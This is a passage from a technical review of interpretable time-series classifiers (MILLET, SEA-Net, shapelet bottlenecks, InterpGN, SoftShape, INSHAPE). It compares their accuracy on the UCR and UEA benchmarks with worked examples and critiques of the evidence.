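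So we should expect a small or negative accuracy gap from MILLET. That gap is evidence about one undemanding kind of explanation. MILLET does not require the embeddings to be readable or to match any real stretch of data, whereas ProtoTSNet's projection step does require such a match.

### Accuracy on 85 UCR datasets

Early and colleagues tested each form of pooling on three backbones: FCN (a plain convolutional network), ResNet (a deeper one with shortcut connections) and InceptionTime. Every result in the table, including those for average pooling, comes from an ensemble of five networks. All the networks trained for up to 1,500 passes through the data with the same fixed settings, so no form of pooling benefited from extra tuning.

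| Pooling | FCN (%) | ResNet (%) | InceptionTime (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global average | 82.8 | 84.3 | 85.3 | 84.1 |
| Attention | 78.1 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| Instance | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Additive | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Conjunctive | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.6 |

Conjunctive pooling raises accuracy by 1.0 points for FCN, 0.2 for ResNet and 0.3 for InceptionTime. Average ranks among 22 methods also improve, from 15.05 to 12.62 for FCN, from 11.74 to 11.34 for ResNet and from 9.72 to 8.98 for InceptionTime. None of these rank improvements is significant by the Nemenyi test, whose critical difference for 22 methods on 85 datasets is about 3.6. For InceptionTime, conjunctive pooling does at least as well as average pooling on 48 datasets and worse on 37. I read this as no measurable loss in accuracy rather than a reliable gain.

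The best MILLET model, InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling, is also close to the strongest black boxes. It averages 85.6% accuracy on the same datasets, compared with 86.0% for HC2 and 85.7% for MultiROCKET+Hydra. HC2 also has a better average rank, at 7.99. On balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, MILLET is slightly ahead of HC2, with 83.4% against 83.0%.

FCN with attention pooling is the exception, scoring 78.1%, which is 4.7 points below average pooling. Adding an explanation lowered measured accuracy in this case. But additive pooling, which should produce the same class scores from the same number of parameters, reaches 83.5% with FCN, so the form of the model cannot explain the 5.4-point difference.

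Two other figures suggest that training or software problems on a few datasets caused the drop in accuracy. FCN's average rank is slightly better with attention pooling than with average pooling (14.93 against 15.05), so it does not do worse on a typical dataset. AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate a class from the others regardless of the cut-off, falls only from 0.929 to 0.927. On the affected datasets, the network may still have separated the classes but put the boundary in the wrong place.

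### How much of the gain comes from other changes

MILLET differs from the original networks in three further ways, and Early and colleagues introduced all three together with the new pooling:

- Positional encoding adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the embeddings, so that the attention network can tell early points from late ones.
- Replicate padding changes what a filter reads when it extends past the end of the series. The original networks fill the space with zeros, which can look like a real drop in the signal. MILLET repeats the last value instead.
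- Dropout randomly sets 10% of the embedding values to zero during training, which discourages overfitting.

Padding and dropout would work just as well with average pooling, so an estimate of how much the explanation reduces accuracy should exclude their effects. Early and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a single InceptionTime network and measured balanced accuracy after each step.

| Version | BeetleFly (%) | Lightning7 (%) | FaceAll (%) | Mean (%) |
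|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 87.0 | 81.9 | 91.0 | 86.7 |
| + conjunctive pooling | 87.0 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| + positional encoding | 90.0 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| + replicate padding | 90.0 | 84.0 | 96.7 | 90.3 |
| + dropout | 92.0 | 84.8 | 97.0 | 91.3 |

The new pooling accounts for about a fifth of the improvement and the new padding for almost half, nearly all of it on FaceAll. If this held across the archive, most of MILLET's advantage would have nothing to do with interpretability. But the three datasets tested are the ones on which MILLET improved InceptionTime the most, so they are weak evidence about the other 82. BeetleFly also has only 20 test series. The shares depend on the order in which the changes were made, as Early and colleagues acknowledge, because they added the new padding only to a network that already had the new pooling.

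The instance pooling results are a better check because they cover all 85 datasets. Instance pooling computes the same class scores as average pooling, so any difference must come from padding, dropout or chance. Positional encoding cannot contribute. All series in a dataset have the same length, so it adds the same amount to every average, and the linear layer's constants can absorb that amount.

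Instance pooling changes accuracy by +0.1 points for FCN, −0.1 for ResNet and +0.2 for InceptionTime. Padding and dropout therefore seem to make almost no difference on average, even though padding matters a lot on FaceAll. Compared with instance pooling, conjunctive pooling gains 0.9 points for FCN, 0.3 for ResNet and 0.1 for InceptionTime. FCN's gain seems to come mostly from attention and perhaps partly from positional encoding, while InceptionTime's gain is too small to attribute to anything.

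The pattern across backbones makes sense if attention mainly helps a network ignore irrelevant stretches of the time series. A stronger network can do that without attention, by learning embeddings near zero for those stretches, so it gains less from attention. Early and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Conjunctive pooling adds little computation. On Fish, a dataset of fish outlines, it increases InceptionTime's training time by 6.0% and its prediction time by 7.3%.

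### WebTraffic, where the evidence has a known place

The UCR datasets do not record which time points determine the class, so Early and colleagues built an artificial dataset, WebTraffic, that does. Each series imitates a week of visits to a website, with one value every ten minutes, 1,008 in total. Traffic peaks in the evenings and at weekends. One class contains only this normal pattern, and each of the other nine adds a different disturbance. In "Cutoff", for example, traffic drops almost to zero, and in "Flip" a stretch of the series runs backwards. The disturbance lasts between six hours and two days and starts at a random time, except in "Spikes", where isolated jumps occur throughout the week. The training and test sets have 500 series each.

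| Pooling | FCN (%) | ResNet (%) | InceptionTime (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global average | 75.6 | 86.0 | 93.4 | 85.0 |
| Attention | 82.0 | 86.6 | 93.6 | 87.4 |
| Instance | 78.2 | 86.2 | 93.8 | 86.1 |
| Additive | 81.4 | 85.8 | 94.0 | 87.1 |
| Conjunctive | 81.8 | 85.0 | 94.0 | 86.9 |

Early and colleagues describe the improvement as 85.0% to 87.4%, but the 87.4% is for attention pooling, which does not give separate explanations for each class. Conjunctive pooling averages 86.9%. With ResNet, it is one point less accurate than average pooling, and with InceptionTime, it classifies three more of the 500 test series correctly.

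On WebTraffic, FCN improves by 6.2 points, far more than on the UCR archive. The dataset suits attention because in most classes at least five of the seven days contain no evidence of the class. But instance pooling, which doesn't change the form of the classifier, also improves FCN by 2.6 points, so padding and dropout probably account for some of the 6.2-point gain.

InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling does worst on "Peak", a smooth temporary rise in traffic. It labels 76% of these series correctly and misclassifies most of the rest as normal weeks. For every other class, it labels at least 86% correctly. In some of the "Peak" errors, the time-point scores still support "Peak" in the right place, but too weakly to decide the label.

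### SEA-Net: a smaller network with the same kind of explanation

Rehman and Mondal wanted a classifier that fits on a microcontroller, which often has only about a megabyte of memory. MILLET with InceptionTime has 423,707 parameters on WebTraffic, which take up about 1.6 megabytes. Replacing conjunctive pooling with average pooling would remove 1,041 parameters, or a quarter of a percent.

Those 1,041 parameters make up the attention network, which reduces each 128-number embedding to 8 numbers (128 × 8 weights and 8 constants) and then to one (8 weights and 1 constant). The time-point scores need no extra parameters, as instance pooling shows. Nearly all of the model's parameters are in the encoder, which computes the embeddings, so Rehman and Mondal replaced the encoder.

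SEA-Net splits ordinary convolution, in which each filter combines all the features of the previous layer, into two steps that use fewer weights. It first filters each feature separately, with filters of 5, 11 and 23 points, and adds up the three results. It then mixes the features at each time step. Mixing 64 features directly would take 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, but SEA-Net reduces them to 16 and expands them again, which takes 2 × 64 × 16 = 2,048. The complete model has 41,324 parameters.

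SEA-Net also changes the pooling. It gives each class its own attention weights and averages only the largest 10% of that class's weighted scores, which is 101 of the 1,008 time points in a WebTraffic series. This "Top-k" pooling prevents a long uneventful stretch from diluting the effect of a short event.

Suppose the model in the four-point example keeps the same attention weights but uses only the largest weighted score for each class. "Abnormal" then scores 2.7 instead of 0.675, and "normal" scores 0.2 instead of −0.075. Top-k pooling keeps only the highest values, so it drops the clear evidence against "normal" at point 2, as it would any strongly negative score unless most of the scores were negative. The prediction is the same here, but the model can ignore a feature that would lead a reader to rule out a class.

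On WebTraffic, SEA-Net averages 93.1% over three training runs, and MILLET averages 88.8% when Rehman and Mondal retrain it with their own procedure. The three SEA-Net runs score 88.8%, 93.8% and 96.6%, so a single run could show anything from no advantage to a large one. A single MILLET network trained with the original procedure averages 92.4%, close to SEA-Net. Rehman and Mondal also developed SEA-Net on this dataset, which favours it in the comparison.

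The UCR results are a better test:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Net, small, Top-k pooling | 41,324 | 81.0 |
| SEA-Net, wide, class-wise pooling | 269,164 | 82.9 |
| MILLET with InceptionTime, retrained | 423,707 | 82.7 |
| MILLET with ResNet, retrained | 506,331 | 81.5 |
| MILLET with FCN, retrained | 267,035 | 81.4 |

"Class-wise" pooling is conjunctive pooling with separate attention weights for each class. The retrained InceptionTime has no result for one easy dataset, ItalyPowerDemand. On the 84 datasets where all these models have results, the retrained InceptionTime and the wide SEA-Net both score 82.7%, and the small SEA-Net scores 80.8%.

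Most of the 1.9-point loss comes from a few datasets. On Mallat, the small SEA-Net scores 76.5% and retrained MILLET scores 96.0%. On InlineSkate, they score 27.6% and 41.8%. The median difference over the 84 datasets is only about 0.2 points.

### Does size cost the accuracy?

Rehman and Mondal conclude that the price "is paid for the size and not the design", and that built-in interpretability need not be given up to make these models small. Their experiments cannot show that the explanation leaves accuracy unaffected, because every accuracy comparison is between two models with some form of built-in explanation. They trained 71 models on WebTraffic and 27 on the UCR archive, including retrained versions of MILLET, but none uses average pooling, which appears in their study only as a parameter count. The share of parameters does not settle the question either, because 1,041 parameters in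 the last stage of a network could change its accuracy a great deal.

For the effect of the explanation itself, then, the evidence is still the original MILLET experiment, with its gaps of −0.2 to −1.0 points.

The evidence for the claim about size is mixed, because the wide model that regains the lost accuracy differs from the small one in more than width. It has 128 features instead of 64, six blocks of layers instead of four, and class-wise instead of Top-k pooling. It also mixes its features directly, without squeezing them first. The squeezing doesn't seem to hurt accuracy, since a small model without it but with Top-k pooling scores 80.9%. The change of pooling is harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement.

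Rehman and Mondal's complete results include a cleaner comparison, in which the small and wide encoders both use a third kind of pooling that forces the attention weights for each class to add up to 1 over the series. The small version has 41,325 parameters and scores 81.1%. The wide one has 269,165, more than six times as many, and scores 81.3%, a gain of only about a quarter of a point.

Models of equal size, on the other hand, can differ considerably:

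| What changes, with size almost constant | Parameters | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, on the wide encoder | about 269,000 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| How the encoder reweights its features, with class-wise pooling | 61,740 | 78.9 | 82.4 |

In the second row, both models multiply each feature by a weight that depends on a summary of the series. The less accurate model uses the features at the last time point, and the more accurate one uses each feature's maximum over time. That choice changes accuracy by 3.5 points, nearly twice the loss that Rehman and Mondal attribute to size. The more accurate model also beats the retrained ResNet, which has eight times as many parameters.

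A SEA-Net with 67,020 parameters, Top-k pooling and an extra branch for sudden changes scores 96.3% on Mallat, slightly more than retrained MILLET. The 41,324-parameter model's large loss of accuracy on Mallat is therefore not inevitable for a small model.

Most of these figures come from single training runs, and Rehman and Mondal report that SEA-Net sometimes does much worse in one run than in the others. In their significance test, most of the differences in the middle of the ranking are not significant. Size may well matter, but so do the pooling and encoder details, and these results do not separate their effects.

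### What stays opaque

With conjunctive pooling, the explanation describes the last step exactly, because the class score is the average of the weighted scores over all time points. The earlier steps are as hard to follow as in any other deep network. A reader can see that time point 212 counted toward "abnormal", but not how the network computed the 128 numbers behind that time point's score.

In LargeKitchenAppliances, a dataset of electricity use, Early and colleagues infer from the highlighted regions that the model associates spikes above five with tumble dryers, long periods just below five with dishwashers, and long periods just above zero with washing machines. In one washing machine recording, the model treats short spikes above five as evidence against the correct label. These rules are plausible and useful, but people inferred them from the highlights, and the model contains no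 threshold at five that anyone could check.

Nor does a highlighted time point always mark where the evidence lies, because its embedding also depends on its neighbours. In the small SEA-Net, the first filter covers 7 steps. Each of the four blocks then has two layers whose widest filter reads 23 points, spaced 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps apart in successive blocks. Together they allow one embedding to depend on

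7 + 2 × 22 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 667 steps,

or up to 333 on either side. The median series length in the 85 UCR datasets is 300. On a typical dataset, every time point's score can therefore draw on the entire series, although nearby steps will probably have more influence than distant ones.

Other researchers share this reservation. *MIHT* (2026), which introduces a decision tree based on multiple instance learning, describes models that apply the technique to deep features as providing "little interpretability". That description is fair if the user needs to check the model's reasoning, but it seems too harsh if the user only needs to know where in the series to look.

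*TimeMIL* (2024) extends the approach to multivariate data and again treats each time point, with all its channels, as one instance. The score for an instance can show a doctor which second of a recording mattered, but not which sensor.

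## Shapelet models: what is lost when only the readable patterns may decide

MILLET leaves its encoder opaque, and its time-point scores do not measurably lower accuracy. Shapelet models are stricter because their classifier receives only a match score for each of a set of short patterns that a person can look at. This restriction lowers accuracy. Lee, Lee and Lee found in *INSHAPE* (2026) that, on the 128 UCR datasets, two designs that decide from selected patterns alone are each about six points less accurate than fuller versions that also use the rest of the series.

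### The shapelet transform

To apply a shapelet s of length L, a program slides it along the series x, measures the Euclidean distance at every position and keeps only the smallest:

d(s, x) = min over positions i of ‖ x[i … i+L−1] − s ‖

Sixty shapelets turn a series of any length into sixty numbers, which are the input to an ordinary classifier such as a decision tree or a linear model.

Suppose a heart recording has the six values 0, 1, 2.5, 1, 0, 0. One shapelet is a peak (1, 3, 1), typical of normal beats, and the other is a dip (0, −2, 0), typical of abnormal ones. The numbers are invented.

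| Shapelet | Steps 1–3 | Steps 2–4 | Steps 3–5 | Steps 4–6 | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2.69 | 0.50 | 2.69 | 3.16 | 0.50 |
| Dip | 3.91 | 4.72 | 3.91 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

The transform replaces the recording with the pair (0.50, 2.24). A tree with the single rule "normal if the distance to the peak is below 1" would label the recording correctly, and a doctor could check that rule against the trace.

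*CNN Kernels Can Be the Best Shapelets* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from GunPoint, which records the hand position of people who either draw and point a gun or just point a finger. Its two shapelets match short flat stretches near the start and end of the gun recordings, where the hand takes the gun out of the holster and puts it back. Video frames confirm the pause at the holster. A straight line can separate the classes using only the distances to these two shapelets, and the model scores 99.7%, against 100% for an ordinary convolutional network. GunPoint suits shapelets, which according to *Scalable Discovery of Time-Series Shapelets* (2015) work well when the classes differ in local variations and less well when they differ in global structure.

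Early methods searched the training data for the most useful subsequences, which takes a long time. LTS, a 2014 method, instead treats the values of each shapelet as parameters and learns them along with a linear classifier. The learned patterns can then drift until they resemble nothing in the data. Qu and colleagues' model, ShapeConv, penalises that drift. It also relies on a useful identity:

‖x − s‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖s‖² − 2 x·s

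A convolutional filter computes the last term, so a layer of shapelets is one convolutional layer with a correction for the size of the two sequences, followed by a maximum over time. A shapelet model has only one such layer, whereas InceptionTime stacks several convolutional layers and can build patterns out of smaller patterns.

ShapeConv passes its distances to a small neural network, so a reader can inspect the patterns but cannot easily follow how the model combines them. In Qu and colleagues' tests, its accuracy averages 85.1% on 125 UCR datasets, ahead of ROCKET's 84.2%. In Lee and colleagues' rerun, which used different data splits, it averages 74.8% on all 128. A ten-point gap for the same method makes comparisons across papers unreliable, so the most useful evidence comes from a single team comparing versions of one design.

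### The shapelet bottleneck

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks*, built a model whose last step is readable too. Their shapelet bottleneck converts each distance into a graded predicate, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the statement "this series contains this shapelet" holds:

p(s, x) = max over positions i of exp( −(ε · distance at i)² )

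An exact match gives 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance grows. With the default ε = 1, the peak in the example gets exp(−0.25) = 0.78 and the dip gets exp(−5) = 0.01.

A linear layer then multiplies each predicate by one weight per class and adds up the results. If "normal" has weights of 1.4 for the peak and −1.2 for the dip, and "abnormal" has −1.1 and 1.5, the scores are 1.08 for normal and −0.85 for abnormal. The weights can be read as a rule that a normal recording should contain the peak and not the dip. The bottleneck compares shapes in the series itself, rather than in a network's internal coordinates as ProtoTSNet does, and a reader could redo the whole calculation by hand.

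A reader would need a long time to go through the model's weights. By default, the model learns ten shapelets for each of six lengths, from 5% to 80% of the series, on every channel. Heartbeat has 61 channels, which makes 3,660 shapelets and 7,320 weights for its two classes. Averaged over the UEA archive, 8.4% of the weights are larger than 0.5 in absolute value and 41.2% are larger than 0.1. If Heartbeat were typical, about 600 of its weights would exceed 0.5 in absolute value.

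A penalty on large weights shortens the list. When Wen and colleagues raised the penalty tenfold, the share of weights above 0.1 fell from 41.2% to 25.9%, and average accuracy stayed at 72.6%. Another tenfold increase reduced the share to 5.8% and accuracy to 70.1%. The much shorter rule was therefore about 2.5 points less accurate here. But the penalty also shrinks the weights in general, so fewer would pass a fixed threshold even if the model relied on just as many shapelets.

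Making the patterns look more like real data causes a larger loss of accuracy. A larger ε makes the predicate fall faster with distance, so only close matches count. Accuracy drops from 72.6% at ε = 1 to 58.6% at ε = 5 and 41.5% at ε = 10. Some of this drop may be a training problem, because a very steep curve gives almost no signal for improving a shapelet that starts far from the data.

Even at the default settings, the shapelet with the largest weight for a class may not look like anything in that class, because the model can recognise a class by the absence of the other classes' shapelets. Wen and colleagues list this as a limitation. It is most pronounced on datasets with two classes.

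### InterpGN: a deep network for the uncertain cases

Wen and colleagues expected the bottleneck to miss some information, so they combined it with an FCN, the plain convolutional network that Early and colleagues also used. The combined model is InterpGN. It mixes the class scores of its two parts according to how confident the bottleneck is:

gate = ( C · Σ q² − 1 ) / ( C − 1 )

final score = gate × bottleneck score + (1 − gate) × network score

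Here C is the number of classes, and the sum runs over the bottleneck's class probabilities q. The gate is 0 when all classes are equally likely and 1 when one class has all the probability.

In the heart example, the bottleneck's scores of 1.08 for "normal" and −0.85 for "abnormal" correspond to probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13, and the gate is 0.56. If the FCN's scores are 0.5 for "normal" and 2.0 for "abnormal", the final scores are about 0.82 and 0.40, so InterpGN predicts "normal" even though the FCN's higher score is for "abnormal". If the bottleneck's probability for "normal" had been only 0.60, the gate would have been 0.04 and the FCN's scores would have determined the prediction.

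Wen and colleagues averaged five training runs on each UEA archive dataset and used the same settings throughout. The ranks are out of 13 methods.

| Model | Mean accuracy, 30 datasets (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Shapelet bottleneck alone | 72.6 | 5.73 |
| FCN alone | 74.6 | 5.00 |
| InterpGN | 76.0 | 3.50 |

InterpGN is significantly more accurate than either of its parts in Wen and colleagues' Wilcoxon tests. Its mean lead over the bottleneck is 3.4 points, and its median lead, calculated from the results for each dataset, is 1.5. EigenWorms, Handwriting and InsectWingbeat account for about two thirds of the mean lead. The mean gap between the bottleneck and the FCN is 2.0 points, and the median gap is about 1. The bottleneck is ahead of the FCN on 12 datasets.

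The gap is a little larger on hospital data. Wen and colleagues took 3,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom died in hospital, and predicted the outcome from nine measurements over the first 48 hours. The bottleneck was right for 65.8% of patients, the FCN for 69.3% and InterpGN for 70.3%. For one patient who died, the bottleneck's explanation was a falling heart rate, rising blood pressure and a drop in oxygen saturation.

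### How much the readable part decides

Wen and colleagues describe InterpGN as keeping its interpretability for most samples. The average gate over the 30 datasets is 0.441, so the FCN has slightly more than half the weight. In the run behind the table above, the bottleneck never decided a case alone. InterpGN can switch the FCN off when the gate exceeds a threshold, but the default threshold is 1, which the gate cannot exceed. Setting it to 0.5 reduces accuracy by only 0.35 points and makes the decision fully readable whenever the gate is above 0.5. That looks like a better setting than the default for anyone who wants explanations.

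The average also hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Bottleneck (%) | FCN (%) | InterpGN (%) | Mean gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpokenArabicDigits | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 0.96 |
| JapaneseVowels | 96.3 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 0.76 |
| SelfRegulationSCP1 | 86.4 | 90.2 | 91.7 | 0.43 |
| Heartbeat | 73.6 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 0.25 |
| Handwriting | 35.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 0.02 |

InterpGN closes the 26-point gap on Handwriting by giving the FCN 98% of the weight, so its accuracy there comes almost entirely from a black box. The weighting also varies between cases in the same dataset. On Epilepsy, Wen and colleagues found that most of the cases with low gates, where the shapelets have little weight, lie on the boundaries between classes. A doctor would get a readable explanation for the clear recordings but little for the doubtful ones, where an explanation would be most useful.

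A high gate also does not mean that the shapelets are good. When Wen and colleagues replaced the FCN with PatchTST, a transformer, the mean gate on Heartbeat rose from 0.25 to 0.95 and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 72.9%. Several prototype networks reached 72.2% on the same dataset, probably by giving every recording the same label. A hybrid's accuracy is also a poor measure of how well its readable half works. With ε = 10, InterpGN still scores 75.2% on the UEA archive, although the bottleneck alone scores 41.5% and the average gate is 0.12.

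### SoftShape and INSHAPE: choosing stretches of the series

The next two models choose segments of each new series instead of using a fixed list of shapelets. The reader therefore sees part of the actual recording rather than a learned pattern that might fit it badly.

*Learning Soft Sparse Shapes for Efficient Time-Series Classification* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced SoftShape, which divides the series into overlapping windows and gives each one an attention score between 0 and 1. The model keeps the high-scoring windows separate, scales them by their scores, and merges the rest into a single summary. Several small networks then process the scaled windows and the summary. Liu and colleagues merge the low-scoring windows instead of discarding them because they could contain useful information. These windows therefore still affect the prediction, which is a drawback for anyone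 trying to interpret it.

INSHAPE removes that influence. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. PELT, a standard algorithm for finding change points, cuts the series where its behaviour changes. It minimises the variation within segments plus a fixed penalty for every cut, so the segments differ in length.
2. A selector, which is a small transformer, takes one segment at a time and outputs the probability of keeping it.
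3. INSHAPE keeps the chosen segments in their original positions and sets everything else to zero.
4. An InceptionTime network classifies the result.

If a recording of 100 steps has segments at steps 1–40, 41–60 and 61–100, and the selector keeps only the middle one, InceptionTime receives 20 original values and 80 zeros, and the explanation is "steps 41–60". The selector and InceptionTime train together, with a penalty on how much the selector keeps. During training, the selector keeps or drops segments at random according to its probabilities, and an approximate gradient is used to adjust it toward choices that helped the classifier.

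INSHAPE keeps an average of 2.4 segments per series on the UCR archive, and together they cover 49.5% of the series. On the UEA archive, it keeps an average of 1.5 segments per series, and they cover 55.4% of the series, averaged over the channels.

### Two restricted models and their full versions

Lee and colleagues ran all these models on the 128 UCR datasets, using 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They also built a restricted version of SoftShape that discards the weaker windows and covers about as much of the series as INSHAPE does.

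| Model | What the final decision can draw on | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LTS | Distances to shapelets | 62.6 |
| ShapeConv | Distances to shapelets | 74.8 |
| Shapelet bottleneck | Graded predicates | 73.8 |
| InterpGN | Graded predicates and a network that reads the whole series | 79.9 |
| SoftShape, restricted | Selected windows | 78.2 |
| SoftShape, full | Selected windows and a summary of the rest | 84.0 |
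| INSHAPE | Selected segments | 84.1 |

The bottleneck scores 6.1 points below InterpGN, and restricted SoftShape scores 5.8 points below the unrestricted version. The losses are similar, but a person can recalculate only the bottleneck's decision. Restricted SoftShape still runs its windows through deep networks, so the restriction ensures only that the other windows had no influence.

The SoftShape figure is also less reliable. Liu and colleagues designed SoftShape to use the merged windows, and the restricted version was made by Lee and colleagues, who built the competing model INSHAPE. Lee and colleagues also ran the other methods with their published settings but searched for the best segmentation and selection penalties for INSHAPE, which favours it in the table. The bottleneck's result is easier to trust, at least on the UEA archive, where Lee and colleagues' rerun averages 72.8% and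 Wen and colleagues' original averages 72.6%.

Mean accuracy is the safer summary here because the ranks in this experiment may be wrong. In the results for each dataset, ShapeNet, another shapelet method, scores 98.2% on GestureMidAirD1, where none of the other six methods exceeds 66%, but only 62.7% on GunPoint, where all six score at least 73%. Its column is probably misaligned with the dataset names, which would distort every method's rank but leave ShapeNet's average unchanged.

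Lee and colleagues also compared two versions of INSHAPE. They clustered the segments it had selected in the training data into a small set of shared patterns for each dataset, so that a reader could learn which patterns the model uses in general. They then replaced every selected segment with the nearest shared pattern before classifying. On 18 UCR datasets, accuracy was 81.5% with the shared patterns and 86.8% with the original segments. Part of the loss may come from stretching or compressing the shared patterns to match the lengths of the segments they replaced.

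It is unknown how much accuracy, if any, INSHAPE loses by setting the unselected parts of a series to zero. Its 84.1% is no worse than the result for full SoftShape, which uses the entire series, but the two models differ in other ways. The natural test would be to run InceptionTime on the same splits with nothing set to zero, and Lee and colleagues report no such baseline. Their only InceptionTime results are for the version inside INSHAPE, which receives the selected segments. Early and colleagues' 85.3% for ordinary InceptionTime isn't comparable because it comes from 85 datasets, different splits and an ensemble of five networks.

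INSHAPE averages 74.3% accuracy on the UEA archive, where Lee's and Wen's teams both used the standard splits. That is 1.5 points above the bottleneck, about level with the FCN (74.6%) and below InterpGN (76.0%).

### Few patterns or many

A rule with sixty patterns is hard to take in, so a user may want to see only the most important ones. Lee and colleagues tested whether those are enough by keeping only the bottleneck's shapelets with the largest weights and measuring accuracy again. They also measured coverage, the share of the series that lies under at least one shapelet when each is placed where it matches best.

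| Patterns in use, UCR archive | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, top 1 | 40.2 | 44.8 |
| Bottleneck, top 2 | 41.5 | 58.7 |
| Bottleneck, top 3 | 42.2 | 68.1 |
| Bottleneck, all | 73.8 | 98.1 |
| INSHAPE, 2.4 segments on average | 84.1 | 49.5 |

With three shapelets, the bottleneck loses more than 31 points of accuracy. On the UEA archive, its accuracy falls from 72.8% to 29.2%. A figure that shows a doctor the top three patterns therefore leaves out most of what the model needs to classify correctly.

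This is weaker evidence that a short readable rule must be inaccurate. The linear layer learned its weights with all the shapelets present, and removing most of them upsets the balance between classes. A model trained with only three shapelets might do much better. INSHAPE also has an easier task because it can use different segments for every series, while the bottleneck's top three shapelets are the same for the whole dataset and can do little to distinguish the 37 classes of Adiac.

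The 98% coverage is partly due to the design. Some of the bottleneck's shapelets are 80% as long as the series, and a pattern of that length covers the middle 60% wherever it matches. Coverage also ignores the weights, so a shapelet with almost no influence counts as much as the most important one. Still, a plot of every matched shapelet would highlight nearly the whole series, and 96.8% of the time steps would lie under more than one shapelet.

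Models use long shapelets because they can improve accuracy. On Herring, a dataset of fish outlines with 512 steps, Qu and colleagues found that ShapeConv scores 61.3% with shapelets of 50 steps and 75.0% with shapelets of 250. The test set has only 64 series, so the difference is about nine series. But a shapelet half as long as the series does little to show which part of the series the classifier relies on.

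### Why the smallest distance cannot encode order

Lee and colleagues built two artificial datasets to isolate one weakness of the shapelet transform. Every series contains two peaks, each 11 steps long, in background noise. In the order dataset, one class has an upward peak followed by a downward one, and the other class has the reverse. In the distance dataset, the peaks are 20 steps apart in one class and 50 in the other. They set the shapelet length to 11 so that each shapelet could match exactly one peak.

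LTS, ShapeNet, ShapeConv and the shapelet bottleneck all did little better than guessing, scoring 52.2% to 53.4% on the order dataset and 49.8% to 55.2% on the distance dataset.

The shapelet transform keeps only the minimum distance between each shapelet and the series. This discards the position of each match, and with it the order of the patterns and the gap between them. It also discards the number of occurrences, as in ProtoTSNet. For example, the series 0, 2, 0, 0, −2, 0 could belong to one class and 0, −2, 0, 0, 2, 0 to the other. If the shapelets are (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0), both occur exactly in both series, so the transform turns each series into the same pair of distances, (0, 0), and no classifier can tell them apart.

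A longer shapelet solves the problem. The pattern 0, 2, 0, 0, −2, 0 has a distance of 0 to the first series and 5.66 to the second. Lee and colleagues note that shapelet models can reach perfect accuracy this way, but the highlighted region then includes the noise between the peaks. INSHAPE avoids this trade-off because its segments stay in their original positions and InceptionTime can use their order.

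Wen and colleagues' results on real data also suggest that the bottleneck loses accuracy before its final layer. They tried two more flexible classifiers in place of the linear layer, one based on pairs of shapelets and the other on attention. On the nine UEA datasets where all three ran, mean accuracy was 70.1% with the linear layer, 68.8% with pairs and 68.6% with attention. Nobody has measured how much of the six-point gap on the UCR archive comes from order and timing. Some of it could come from other features that shapelets capture badly, such as frequency content.

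### Where INSHAPE looked, and how it decided

INSHAPE's accuracy comes with a weaker explanation than the bottleneck's, because a user can see which segments reached InceptionTime but not how the network used them. That hidden step greatly affects accuracy. When Lee and colleagues replaced InceptionTime on the 18 datasets, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.1% with ModernTCN and 78.6% with TimesNet, although the selected share of the series stayed around half.

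Segment scores would tell the user more. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a model that splits the series into segments, called patches, and computes each class score as an exact sum of one contribution per patch. The user can see how much each patch counted for or against a class, although small neural networks still compute the contributions. They add that such a model may rely on background noise, and its explanation would then accurately show that reliance.

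INSHAPE's selector can also leak the label. The selector and the classifier are trained together to predict the label, and nothing prevents the selector from encoding the class in its choice of segments. It might keep an early segment when it detects class A and a late one when it detects class B. InceptionTime could then predict the class from the position of the zeros and ignore the values. The selector would have done the classification, and the highlighted segments would encode its result instead of showing the evidence. INSHAPE's selector processes one segment at a time, which limits the possible codes, but it could still keep only segments that look like class A, so that an empty series would mean class B.

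Lee and colleagues report a result like this on ItalyPowerDemand, an easy dataset with two classes. The version with ModernTCN keeps an average of 0.71 segments per series and is 94.1% accurate. Across the 219 test series, that works out at 155 segments and 206 correct labels. Those segments can come from at most 155 series, so at least 64 series kept none. ModernTCN received only zeros for these series and had to give them all the same label. It made only 13 errors, so at least 51 of the 64 belonged to the same class. For these series, the selector in effect determined the label by keeping nothing, and the explanation contained no segments.

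The absence of a pattern can be legitimate evidence. The bottleneck uses it too, through its negative weights, but it identifies which pattern is missing. INSHAPE with InceptionTime keeps an average of 1.14 segments per series on this dataset, so the same arithmetic cannot show whether it leaves any series without a segment.

There is some evidence that the selected segments are meaningful. Lee and colleagues found that the shared patterns in ECG5000, a dataset of single heartbeats, consistently fell within or near the QRS complex, the sharp spike that cardiologists use to tell normal beats from abnormal ones. The segments are therefore unlikely to be an arbitrary code on this dataset, though InceptionTime could still be relying more on their position than their shape.

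A direct test would be to train a classifier on the pattern of kept and blanked steps alone, with every kept value replaced by 1. If it predicted the labels well, the choice of segments would contain much of the information. Lee and colleagues report no such test. Its result would need careful interpretation because PELT places its cuts according to the data, so even a selection that did not encode the label would reveal something about when the signal changed.

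## Readable classifiers on symbolic patterns, intervals and summary statistics

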